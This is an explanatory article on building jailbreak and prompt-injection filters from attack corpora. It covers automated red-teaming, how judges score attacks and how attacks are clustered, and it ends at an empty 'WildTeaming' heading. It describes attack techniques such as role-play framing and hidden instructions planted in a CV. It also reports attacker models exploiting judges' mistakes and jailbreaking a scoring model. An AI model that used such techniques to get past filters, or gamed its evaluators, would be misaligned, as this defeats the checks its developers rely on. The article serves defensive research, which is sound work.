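# Blocking Model Inputs with Collections of Red-Team Attacks, and the Risk of Overfitting to Known Attacks

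## Filters built from examples of attacks

Developers normally train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. But people keep finding wordings that get the model to answer anyway. Many developers therefore place a second, usually much smaller program between the user and the model. This filter, also called a guardrail or input classifier, checks each incoming text and either blocks it or lets it through.

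Developers often build a filter from examples. They collect texts that have already gotten past a model's refusals (the attack corpus), add ordinary harmless texts, and adjust the filter until it separates the two groups. Some of the attacks come from red teaming, in which a developer attacks its own system, or pays others to, to find weaknesses before an outsider exploits them. A red team can consist of staff, outside specialists, members of the public who earn a bounty for each weakness, or other language models that generate attacks automatically. More attacks come from real traffic and public forums. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless requests. Most of the attacks came from forums and from an archived website where users posted attacks and voted on how well they worked.

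### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and payloads

Attacks on a language model differ in who writes the hostile text. The user writes it in a jailbreak, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as an attack by the system's primary user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. In a prompt injection, a third party plants the text in a document, web page or email that the model will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, so the user is the victim of the attack.

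Writers disagree on how to use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, while Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticised an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for doing the same. NIST calls the CV case indirect prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that screens only what the user types never processes the CV.

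Most attacks also have two separable parts, a payload (the forbidden request) and a technique (the disguise around it). Suppose a bakery's chatbot has instructions never to reveal the recipe for its lemon cake. It refuses a customer who simply asks for the recipe, but when another customer asks for a short play in which a grandmother dictates the recipe to her grandson, it writes out the quantities. The request for the recipe is the payload, and the play is the technique. The same play could be reused with a different payload, such as a request for what the bakery pays for its butter.

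Piet and colleagues write an attack as *e* | *p*, an exploit (their word for the technique) followed by a payload. Because one exploit can be paired with many payloads, a large corpus may contain few techniques. About 3,000 of their 3,900 attacks came from the voting website, and the researchers produced those 3,000 by repeatedly sampling from only 76 distinct exploits and pairing them with different payloads.

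### The blocked region

A filter works by scoring. For an input *x* it computes a number *f*(*x*), higher for inputs that look more like attacks, and the developer picks a threshold *t*. The blocked region is the set of all inputs that score at or above the threshold:

B = {x : f(x) ≥ t}

If *t* is 0.8, the filter blocks an input that scores 0.83 and lets one that scores 0.79 through to the model. The region's boundary is where the score equals the threshold.

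*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes filters that compute a simple threat score from keywords, text patterns and the structure of the input, then block or clean up any input that scores above a preset threshold. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, used a method that takes more compute, fine-tuning a whole language model to do the scoring.

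Other filters fall between these and work on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts are close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With only two numbers, "bake a cake" might become (0.9, 0.1), "make a sponge" (0.8, 0.2) and "mend a bicycle" (0.1, 0.9). The first two texts are about 0.14 apart, and the first and third are about 1.13 apart. Peng and colleagues built one of these filters with logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

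With every method, the developer supplies examples instead of listing every input in B. The training procedure uses these examples to determine *f*, which assigns a score to every possible text, including texts unlike any of the examples.

Developers often use harmless traffic to set a filter's threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic built to stop requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set the thresholds so that the filters refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They used attacks to set the threshold only for a first-stage screen, which takes little compute and triggers a closer check instead of a refusal. They chose a threshold at which this screen flagged the vast majority of their red-team examples. How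 much a filter blocks therefore depends on how many wrongly refused users the developer will accept, as well as on what the corpus contains.

Three sets of inputs need keeping apart:

- A, all the attacks that would work, meaning every input that would make the unfiltered model break its rules
- K, the attacks that the defenders have found so far
- B, the inputs that the filter blocks

The known attacks, K, are presumably a very small part of A, the set of all possible attacks. A developer who trains a filter on K hopes that B, the set of inputs the filter blocks, will include all of A and no harmless requests.

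A filter can miss attacks, which are the inputs in A but outside B, and it can wrongly block harmless inputs that fall inside B. *ASTRA*, by Xu, Shen and colleagues, illustrates the second failure with a coding model that developers have tuned to refuse requests for ransomware, and which then also refuses to write a program that encrypts the user's own private data. Their example concerns a tuned model and not a separate filter, but a filter can fail in the same way because the harmless request lies close to the forbidden one. B will also contain some attempted attacks that would have failed anyway, and Piet and colleagues allow a filter either to block those or to let them pass.

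A developer can find the attacks in K that lie outside B by running the corpus through the filter, and can then retrain it, but nobody has a list of the attacks in A that lie outside both K and B. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to attackers with more time, resources or luck, and Cunningham and colleagues report an example. Participants in a bounty programme made 569,000 queries without finding a single technique that drew answers to all the target questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks (techniques that work on most of the forbidden questions in a field) for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

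The set of possible attacks, A, also changes. When a model becomes able to read a new cipher, attacks written in that cipher become possible, even if nobody has changed the filter.

### Putting numbers on the mismatch

Three rates recur in this field. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result, so if 12 attempts in 100 do, the rate is 12%. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, so 10 out of 200 is 5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks, so 2 out of 1,000 is 0.2%. The first two rates differ because a successful attack has to get past the filter and then obtain a harmful answer from the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines success this way.

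Attack success rates from different papers are seldom comparable. Some researchers average over all attempts, while others count a forbidden goal as reached if any one of several attempts reaches it. With 10 attempts at each of 100 goals, 50 successes give a rate of 5% by the first method, but 40% by the second if they fall on 40 different goals. Under the second method, the number of attempts alone can change the rate greatly. When Luo and Han gave undisguised forbidden requests to Vicuna, an older open-weight model, the rate was 58% with 5 attempts per goal and 98% with 80.

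A false negative rate means little without the false positive rate, because a filter could catch every attack by blocking every input. Piet and colleagues therefore compared detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. One was Meta's PromptGuard, which was trained on a large corpus of attacks to classify inputs as benign, injection or jailbreak, according to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025). It missed 13.1% of the attacks, while a detector that Piet and colleagues had trained on the first month of their own data missed 2.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the second detector, because its training and test examples came from the same sources.

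### Where the filter sits

Luo and Han divide the defence of a language model into six stages, from training the model to checking its finished answer. Training the model to refuse changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An input filter leaves the weights unchanged and acts before the model produces anything, while an output filter acts on the answer.

Blocking a request at the input saves the computation needed to answer it, as Wang and colleagues point out. Peng and colleagues chose input filters because they add little delay and let the reply appear on the user's screen word by word. But a well-disguised request may look innocent until the model has answered it. An output filter can check the answer, but the answer may make little sense without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced a pair of separate input and output filters with a single classifier that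 scores the request, then keeps scoring the reply in light of the request as the model produces it. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half, though that ratio is rough because it is based on only 15 weaknesses. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run, but the team later reduced that cost.

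Combining defences helps most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model behind it complies with 20%. If these failures are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. If the model complies with every attack the filter misses, 10% do. NIST raises the possibility that detection systems' failures are correlated with those of the models they monitor.

### Why developers work from examples

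The main advantage of a separate classifier is that developers can update it far more often than the model it protects. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues observe that the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest attacks. Their classifier had three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they trained it on a single GPU and updated it every week. Since no defence has yet proved unbeatable, Peng and colleagues propose relying on fast updates, with developers watching for new attacks and blocking each class of them after seeing only a handful of instances.

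Using examples also spares the developer the difficult task of defining a type of attack in words. A developer who cannot state what all role-play attacks have in common can still collect fifty of them and rely on training to find the common feature. However, the feature the filter learns may not be the one that makes the attacks work.

Computer security had filters built from examples of attacks before language models did. Early antivirus programs compared files against a list of signatures, short sequences of bytes that analysts had extracted from captured malicious programs. An altered program could evade detection until the vendor issued a new signature, so vendors issued them constantly. Spam filters first used fixed word lists and later used statistics. The software counted which words appeared in mail that users had marked as spam, scored each new message, and diverted those with high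 scores. When spammers began misspelling the telltale words, users marked those messages too, and the filters learned the misspellings. Piet and colleagues liken jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which is meant to stop known attacks and, with luck, new ones. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the older term, describing "jailbreak signature" methods that search an input for patterns typical of attempts to override a model's instructions.

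David C advises caution about any defence that amounts to blocking known bad content, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack" that would avoid such a filter. This objection is decisive against his example, a filter that looks for one fixed phrase. It has less force against a trained classifier, which also blocks many rewordings that no one supplied as examples. But how many it blocks, and whether they include the ones an attacker will think of next, can't be determined from the way the filter was built. A developer can check, attack by attack, that B contains K, but the question remains what that implies about the rest of A.

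## Generating variations of attacks at scale

People write attacks slowly, so developers use language models to enlarge K, the set of known attacks. They may generate variations of a known attack, changing its wording or payload but keeping its technique, or they may search for techniques that K doesn't contain yet.

One customer got the lemon cake recipe by asking for a play. To generate variations of that attack, a developer could have the grandmother dictate a different recipe, replace her with an uncle, or translate the play into Spanish. A thousand such texts would cover that technique well, but they would not include a customer getting the recipe by asking the chatbot to correct a recipe card full of wrong quantities. Somebody has to find that second technique before a developer can generate variations of it.

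OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person came up with and asks it to find all the variations. OpenAI also credits GPT-Red with discovering a type of attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, although a separate team came up with a very similar one around the same time.

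### Composition

The simplest way to generate attacks is to start with a seed request *s* and apply rewriting operators to it. An operator is a fixed rule or a prompted language model that takes one text and returns an altered one. Applying *k* operators in turn gives

x = oₖ(… o₂(o₁(s)) …)

If *s* is the request for the lemon cake recipe, *o*₁ might rewrite it as a play and *o*₂ might translate the play into Spanish. The order can matter, because a translation will probably remove any spelling mistakes that an earlier operator added.

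With 10 operators and sequences of up to three steps, each seed has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 variations, so 100 seeds have 111,000. Some won't work, since three rewrites in a row may garble the payload. More importantly, all of them come from the same 10 operators, so a filter that has learned to recognise those 10 could block nearly the whole collection and still miss an attack built with a different operator.

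Payloads can go through the same process. For comparison, *ARES* (2026) recreates an existing pipeline in which a language model expands a seed list of harmful intentions and then disguises them.

### Imitation

Imitation starts from a complete attack and needs no list of operators. The developer shows a language model one successful attack, asks it to describe the strategy, and then asks it to apply that strategy to other payloads. Peng and colleagues generate variations of newly observed attacks in roughly this way before training their filter. The method suits fast updates because nobody has to work out how to program the new technique.

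But the copies can only be as good as the model's description of the strategy. Suppose the model describes the grandmother play as "ask for fiction" and writes sonnets and detective stories about cake. If the chatbot complied with the original because one character was dictating to another, most of these copies will fail. If the model instead describes the strategy as "a grandmother dictates to her grandson", the copies will work, but they will all include a grandmother, and a filter trained on them may learn to detect little more than that word.

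Developers can also repeat this imitation in a loop. *ARES* built one such baseline from earlier work, in which a small language model started with a few hand-written attacks and wrote new ones. A safety classifier evaluated each attempt, and the successful ones were added to the examples for the next round. The risk is that attacks that succeed early get copied most, so much of the final corpus descends from one or two seeds that happened to work.

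### Quality-diversity search

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes this narrowing as a general trade-off between success and variety. Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) succeed more often than models that are only prompted, but their attacks are very alike. Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms, addresses this by making each attack compete only against others of the same kind.

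The algorithm keeps its archive as a grid. One axis might be the type of harm and the other the style of attack, and each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. *RainbowPlus* (2025) gives pseudocode for the standard version, MAP-Elites, which picks a stored item at random, changes it, scores the result and determines which cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds an item with a lower score, the new item goes in.

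Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this to attacks on language models, with a grid of 10 risk categories by 10 attack styles. Each iteration of their method has five steps:

1. Draw an attack from the archive as the parent, and choose a cell for its offspring, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the parent twice, first to change the risk category and then to change the style. (This is composition with two operators.)
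3. Discard the candidate if its wording overlaps too much with the parent's.
4. Send the candidate to the target model.
5. Have a judge model compare the target's answer with its answer to the attack already in the cell, and keep whichever attack drew the more harmful answer.

A small version can be worked by hand. Suppose the bakery's red team uses two secrets and two styles, and scores each attack from 0 to 1 by how much the chatbot gives away. (Rainbow Teaming compares answers in pairs, but scores are easier to follow.) The archive starts like this:

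| | Play | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Supplier prices | empty | 0.70 |

The algorithm draws the recipe play as the parent and "supplier prices, misspelling" as the destination. The first rewrite has the grandmother reveal what the bakery pays for butter, and the second turns this into a misspelt request for the butter price. The chatbot's answer scores 0.75, higher than the old attack's 0.70, so the new attack replaces the old one in the cell.

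The next candidate, another play about the recipe, scores 0.85. The algorithm discards it because the attack already in its cell scores 0.90, even though the new attack works and may work for a different reason. A third candidate, a play about supplier prices, scores only 0.10, but the algorithm adds it to the archive because its cell was empty.

Wang, Xue and colleagues measure an archive by its QD-Score, the sum of its scores, and by its coverage, the share of its cells that are filled. Over these three candidates, the QD-Score rises from 2.00 to 2.15 and coverage from 75% to 100%. Full coverage means only that every cell contains an attempt, and one of the four attempts here hardly worked.

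Their own method trains four attacker models on a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles, or 154 cells. It asks an attacker for a particular combination of category and style. The reward is the product of the answer's harmfulness score, the probability that the answer falls in the requested category, and the probability that the attack has the requested style. An attack with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a reward of 0.36, so a very harmful answer gets a low reward if the attack used the wrong style. During training, each cell keeps several attacks instead of one, and a new attack replaces the weakest once the cell is full. They report improvements of about 26% in QD-Score and 28% in coverage over earlier methods.

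Attacks in different cells of the grid can still be very similar. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the attacks in Rainbow Teaming's archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the wording check in step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the attacks also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the algorithm reused its most effective attacks across cells.

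They also tested what a model learns from such a corpus. They generated 15 archives and fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the attacks in 12 of them. The success rate of attacks in the remaining three fell from 92% to 0.3%. They then reran the search from scratch against the fine-tuned model, and 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked. The three held-back archives closely resembled the training data because they came from the same generator aimed at the same original model. The new search used the same method but could adapt to what the model had learned. The experiment tested a model's own refusals rather than a filter, but a developer who tests a filter only on leftover attacks from the same generator could similarly overestimate how well it works.

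The attacks in the archive also depend on the target model. Attacks that the search found against Mistral 7B, which is easier to attack, succeeded only 1% of the time against Llama 2-chat 7B, while attacks found against Llama succeeded 64% of the time against Mistral. A developer who builds a corpus by attacking a weak model may collect very few attacks that work against a stronger one.

The attacks a search can find depend most on the traits chosen for the axes. An attack that unfolds over several messages would not fit well in Rainbow Teaming's archive, where every item is a single prompt. In Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, a judge model assigns each attack to one of 11 listed styles. It puts an attack in any other style under the closest listed one, where the attack has to outscore others it barely resembles.

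### Learned selection

WildTeaming, an earlier system, drew harmful requests and techniques at random from a large pool gathered from the internet and had a language model combine them into attacks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) kept the pool but replaced the random draw with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The bandit has to balance options that have worked well against options it has hardly tried.

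The pool contains 50,500 requests and 13,311 techniques, which Zymet and colleagues say can be combined in over 8 trillion ways. They round both numbers down and combine each request with two techniques: 50,000 × 13,000² = 8.45 trillion. This counts the same two techniques in reverse order as a separate combination, so ignoring order would roughly halve the total. Their main experiments used only one technique per attack, which leaves about 672 million combinations. None of these totals is a good measure of variety, because they all reuse the same 13,311 techniques.

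In each trial, the system draws 500 combinations at random. It represents each request and each technique by an embedding of 10 numbers, and a neural network with only 2,201 weights predicts how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The system then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centered on the prediction, with the uncertainty as its spread, and picks the combination with the highest score. Suppose one combination has a predicted success of 0.30 with a spread of 0.05, and another has 0.20 with a spread of 0.20. The second will score higher in about 31% of draws, so the system keeps trying combinations whose predictions are uncertain.

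An attacker model then writes an attack from the chosen request and technique, the target model answers, a judge labels the answer, and the network adjusts its weights. The system never reuses a combination that has already succeeded.

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each of three open-weight models. They tried one version of the bandit that leaned towards exploring and another that leaned towards repeating what had worked. These are the attack success rates, according to the judge:

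| Target model | Random combination | Exploring bandit | Exploiting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes the gain as more than a doubling, but that is true only of the exploiting bandit, which also succeeds with the same requests repeatedly. Against Llama-3-70B, random combination had 876 successes across 864 different requests. The exploiting bandit had 4,500 successes across 1,052 requests, about five times as many successes but only 22% more requests. The exploring bandit had 1,552 successes, but they covered 1,321 requests. For a developer who wants a broad corpus, the exploring bandit may well be better despite its lower success rate.

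The exploiting bandit used 2,933 different techniques, compared with 876 for random combination. It had found requests that the model was poorly guarded against and kept pairing them with new techniques. Zymet and colleagues suggest that their target models are guarded against particular kinds of request but not necessarily against particular kinds of technique. If so, an attack's success may depend more on the request than on the technique, and a filter trained on the resulting corpus would be trained on many copies of the same few requests.

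Learned selection can only choose from what is already in its pool. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the exploring bandit's successful attacks against Llama-3-70B, they found 14 topics and nine families of technique, including role-play and fictional framing. Help Net Security notes that these match the pool's documented categories, so the bandit was finding known weaknesses more efficiently. Zymet and colleagues present this partly as a strength, since a safety team may want a system that reliably searches all known attacks. They also acknowledge that methods that invent their own techniques could find some that are new to red-teaming.

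### Self-play

In self-play, attacker and defender train against each other, so the attacker's target keeps changing. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method with about as much computing power as OpenAI had recently used for the reinforcement learning of its main models.

Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results or editing code. The training program picks a defender model to do the task, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to delete files. The attacker, GPT-Red, drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on the result. Automated checks reject the final version if it breaks the rules, and a rejected attack earns no reward. If the attack passes, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker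 earns a reward if it achieves its goal, the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task, and training then updates both models.

Once the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. This should push the attacker towards new techniques, whereas copying or recombining old ones does not. But in early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by training GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that it had to find what each one was vulnerable to.

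OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found working attacks on an earlier model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a 2025 contest, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that this result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 itself to resist them, rather than to define which inputs to block. A developer could also add the same attacks to a filter's corpus, and would face much the same question of how well they cover the range of possible attacks.

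The results for GPT-5.6 vary greatly with the test. OpenAI reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are placed in the conversation and not in a document the model reads. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues kept the strongest attacks, some whole datasets and all of agentic coding, where a model works on software by itself, out of training. On these tests the model resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. The gap between the direct and indirect results doesn't measure overfitting directly, because the figures cover different kinds of attack and OpenAI picked some of the held-back ones for their strength. But it does show that the 0.05% is weak evidence of how the model handles attacks unlike those in training. The model resisted every attack in a set of indirect injections that people wrote for the 2025 contest.

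Rewards and training scenarios limit which attacks self-play finds. GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-message attacks, and jailbreaks for forbidden content, and MIT Technology Review reports that it is weak at the first two. The validity rules also exclude some attacks. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues reject any attack that already contains the forbidden material and merely asks for a change such as a translation, because the answer would give the attacker nothing materially new. They also reject attacks that don't resemble plausible conversations. Both rules are sensible for their purpose, but a filter built from this corpus would be based on few attacks of either kind.

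### How a judge decides that an attack worked

All these methods need a way to decide whether an attack succeeded. People can't read thousands of answers a day, so developers use an automated judge, a program that takes the forbidden request and the model's answer and returns a verdict or a score.

Early judges checked only whether the answer opened with a stock refusal. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. Other researchers borrowed classifiers built to detect toxic language, but these can flag toxic answers that ignore the request and miss dangerous answers that are polite. Many newer judges are language models given a description of what counts as success. StrongReject first checks for a refusal and then rates how convincing and specific the answer is. JADES splits the request into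 weighted sub-questions and scores each separately. For the lemon cake, the sub-questions might cover the ingredients, the quantities and the oven temperature, so "flour, sugar and lemons" would earn only part of the score.

Mu compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. One has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals, and people had labeled 73 of these as successful attacks. JADES matched the human labels 95.2% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, which prompts a language model for a single overall verdict, matched them 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the attacks it labeled successful had succeeded. If a developer had used it to fill a corpus, more than a third of the entries would have been failed attacks. The human labels contain some mistakes, and the team that built JADES also built one of the datasets, though JADES came first on the other one as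 well.

A judge's mistakes matter more as the target model gets safer. On the 330 answers, JADES caught about 92% of real successes and wrongly accepted 3.9% of failures. If 10,000 attempts against a well-defended model included 100 real successes, JADES would pass 92 real successes and 386 failures at those rates, so about 81% of the new corpus would be failed attacks. JADES might accept a smaller share of failures when most of them are plain refusals, but it accepted 5.8% on Mu's other dataset, which does include refusals.

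This calculation assumes that the generator doesn't exploit the judge's mistakes, but a generator rewarded by a judge tends to do so. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports, based on Samvelyan's account, that the first version of Rainbow Teaming scored answers with a single model, and that the search jailbroke that model as well as the target. The team switched to comparing answers in pairs, which was harder to fool, but the results still needed checking. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied Rainbow Teaming to cybersecurity, an automated judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts counted 100% of the attacks on four models as successful, while human experts put the figure between 80% and 94%.

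Attacks can also produce answers that judges can't grade reliably. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the distorted text that attacks sometimes produce and on answers from unfamiliar models, and found that they performed close to chance. Averaging the scores of several judges did not fix the problem. Mu's results were much more encouraging, possibly because Mu used existing datasets of answers from a handful of older models. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the output of a new attack generator.

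Some false successes come from system faults rather than from how the judge reads an answer. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) lists cases where the filter was unavailable, or where a checking program had broken down and let everything through. An attacker model rewarded during such a fault learns from attacks that did not actually succeed.

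Wallace and colleagues give an example of a rule failing on a harmless request. A defender had instructions not to output certain symbols, and a program checked its answers for them. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. They say their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. If the request went into a corpus as a successful attack, training a filter on it would push the filter towards blocking harmless requests for Chinese text.

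Entries that look like ordinary requests do more harm in a corpus than failed role-play attempts, because they make the filter more likely to block harmless traffic. A developer may be happy to block the failed role-play attempts anyway.

The opposite mistake, calling a real success a failure, is harder to notice than a false success because the generator drops the attack, so a person reviewing the corpus afterwards won't see it. A bandit or a self-play attacker also learns to avoid similar attacks. If the judge is bad at reading some language, for example, the corpus will contain few attacks that draw answers in that language, even if such attacks work well.

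## Grouping successful attacks and summarising each group

A large attack run produces more successful attacks than a developer can reasonably read. The exploiting bandit that Zymet and colleagues ran against Llama-3-70B produced 4,500, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take 150 hours. Much of that review would be repetitive, because thousands of attacks may use fewer than a hundred techniques, as in the corpus of Piet and colleagues.

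When one attack technique has 2,000 examples and another has three, the second hardly affects the filter's training. Developers therefore sort successful attacks into groups, ideally one per technique, and write a short summary of each group. They can then see which techniques the collection covers and give the small groups more weight in training.

### From a pile of attacks to a few groups

The developer starts by deleting copies. Exact copies are easy to find. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public collections of prompt injections and removed the exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct texts. Finding near-copies, such as two attacks that differ only in a character's name, requires a measure of similarity.

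For this the developer computes an embedding of each attack and compares the embeddings, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To get the top of the fraction, a developer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. "Bake a cake" was (0.9, 0.1) and "make a sponge" was (0.8, 0.2), so the top is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The lengths are about 0.906 and 0.825, which multiply to 0.747, so the similarity is 0.74 / 0.747 = 0.99. The similarity between "bake a cake" and "mend a bicycle", at (0.1, 0.9), is 0.22. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The developer might delete one of any two attacks with a similarity above 0.95.

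The developer then clusters the remaining attacks, sorting them into groups of similar ones. In k-means, a common method, the developer has to guess the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each attack to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its attacks, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Every attack ends up in a group, even if it resembles nothing else in the corpus.

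Another method joins any two attacks whose similarity exceeds a threshold. It doesn't require choosing *k*, but it can link dissimilar attacks through a chain of similar ones. Suppose attacks A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and so do B and C. With a threshold of 0.75, all three end up in the same group, although the similarity of A and C could be as low as 0.28.

The developer then picks a representative, often the attack with the highest average similarity to the rest of its group. In that chain it would be B, with an average of 0.8 against 0.54 for each of the other two. The most typical attack isn't necessarily the most effective, so it may be worth keeping both. A language model summarises what the representative and a few other members have in common.

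A person or another model has to check that each summary fits the attacks in its group, and fits them better than it fits attacks in other groups. A stricter check is to have a language model write new attacks from the summary alone, then test them. If they fail, the summary probably leaves out something that made the original attacks work.

Another way to group attacks is to merge the ones that a detector confuses. In *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors*, Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that make tiny changes to a picture to fool an image classifier. They trained a detector to identify which of 11 methods had produced an altered picture, merged the methods it couldn't reliably tell apart, and reported an accuracy of 93.5% on the merged groups. Merging makes the task easier, so the accuracy is partly due to the grouping.

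### Grouping by payload or by technique

All of this assumes that similar embeddings mean similar techniques, and often they don't. Take four attacks on the bakery's chatbot, with two payloads and two techniques. The attacker wants either the lemon cake recipe or the supplier prices, and either asks for a play or asks the chatbot to correct a list full of wrong figures. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, two that depend on the payload and two that depend on the technique:

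| Attack | Recipe | Prices | Play | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recipe, by play | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: recipe, by correction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: prices, by play | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D: prices, by correction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every list has length √5. A and B share a payload and have a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8, while A and C share a technique and have a similarity of 1/5 = 0.2. Any sensible algorithm told to make two groups will put A with B and C with D, giving one group about recipes and one about prices. Swapping the 1s and 2s gives A and C a similarity of 0.8, and the groups become plays and corrections. The attacks and the algorithm are the same in both cases, but the groups change because the embedding gives different weights to payload and technique.

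The summaries, and any filter built from them, would differ a great deal. A developer who reads "requests for the recipe" may block questions about cake but still let attackers use the play to extract other secrets. One who reads "requests for a play in which a character dictates" may block requests from drama students.

Ordinary embedding models tend to place attacks with the same payload closer together than attacks with the same technique, because they are trained to place texts about the same subject close together. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, found average similarities of roughly 0.55 to 0.65 for attacks that shared only a payload and 0.35 to 0.40 for attacks that shared only a technique. Grouping by subject can easily be mistaken for success. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) ran k-means on plain harmful requests about cyberattacks, with *k* set to 14 to match its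 14 hand-made categories, and took the result as support for those categories. But the categories were subjects, such as malware, and the requests had no disguises, so the clusters couldn't have revealed anything about technique.

Removing the payloads may not fully solve the problem. Damianakis and Psounis tested something close to this with 4,663 attack templates stripped of their payloads. They used a language model to label the techniques in each template, then compared those labels with clusters that k-means had formed without using the labels. On their scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. An ordinary embedding model scored 0.36, and the same model scored 0.51 when they instructed it to represent how a text was constructed rather than what it asked for.

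The instruction improved the clustering, but without it the model scored below the 0.40 that would have come from sorting the templates by source collection and ignoring their text. Even with the instruction, templates from different collections that used exactly the same techniques shared a cluster in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 15% for random pairs. The clusters partly reflected each collection's writing style. A developer who pools attacks from staff, bounty hunters and forums could easily end up with three clusters for the same technique.

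In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, which correspond closely to payload and technique. They built a collection of prompt pairs that share exactly one of the two. In the bakery example, A and B share a goal, and A and C share a framing. The module takes a language model's internal activations and produces two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training makes the goal lists of A and B more similar, does the same for the framing lists of A and C, and makes the lists of prompts that don't match less similar. Clustering on the framing lists alone should then group prompts by technique, although Farzam and colleagues used them to detect unusual framings, not to sort a corpus. They deliberately don't separate goal and framing completely, because not every framing makes sense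 with every goal.

A simpler approach is to have a language model describe each attack's technique and then embed the description instead of the attack. WildTeaming and the Essence-Driven Defense Framework both do this.

### WildTeaming

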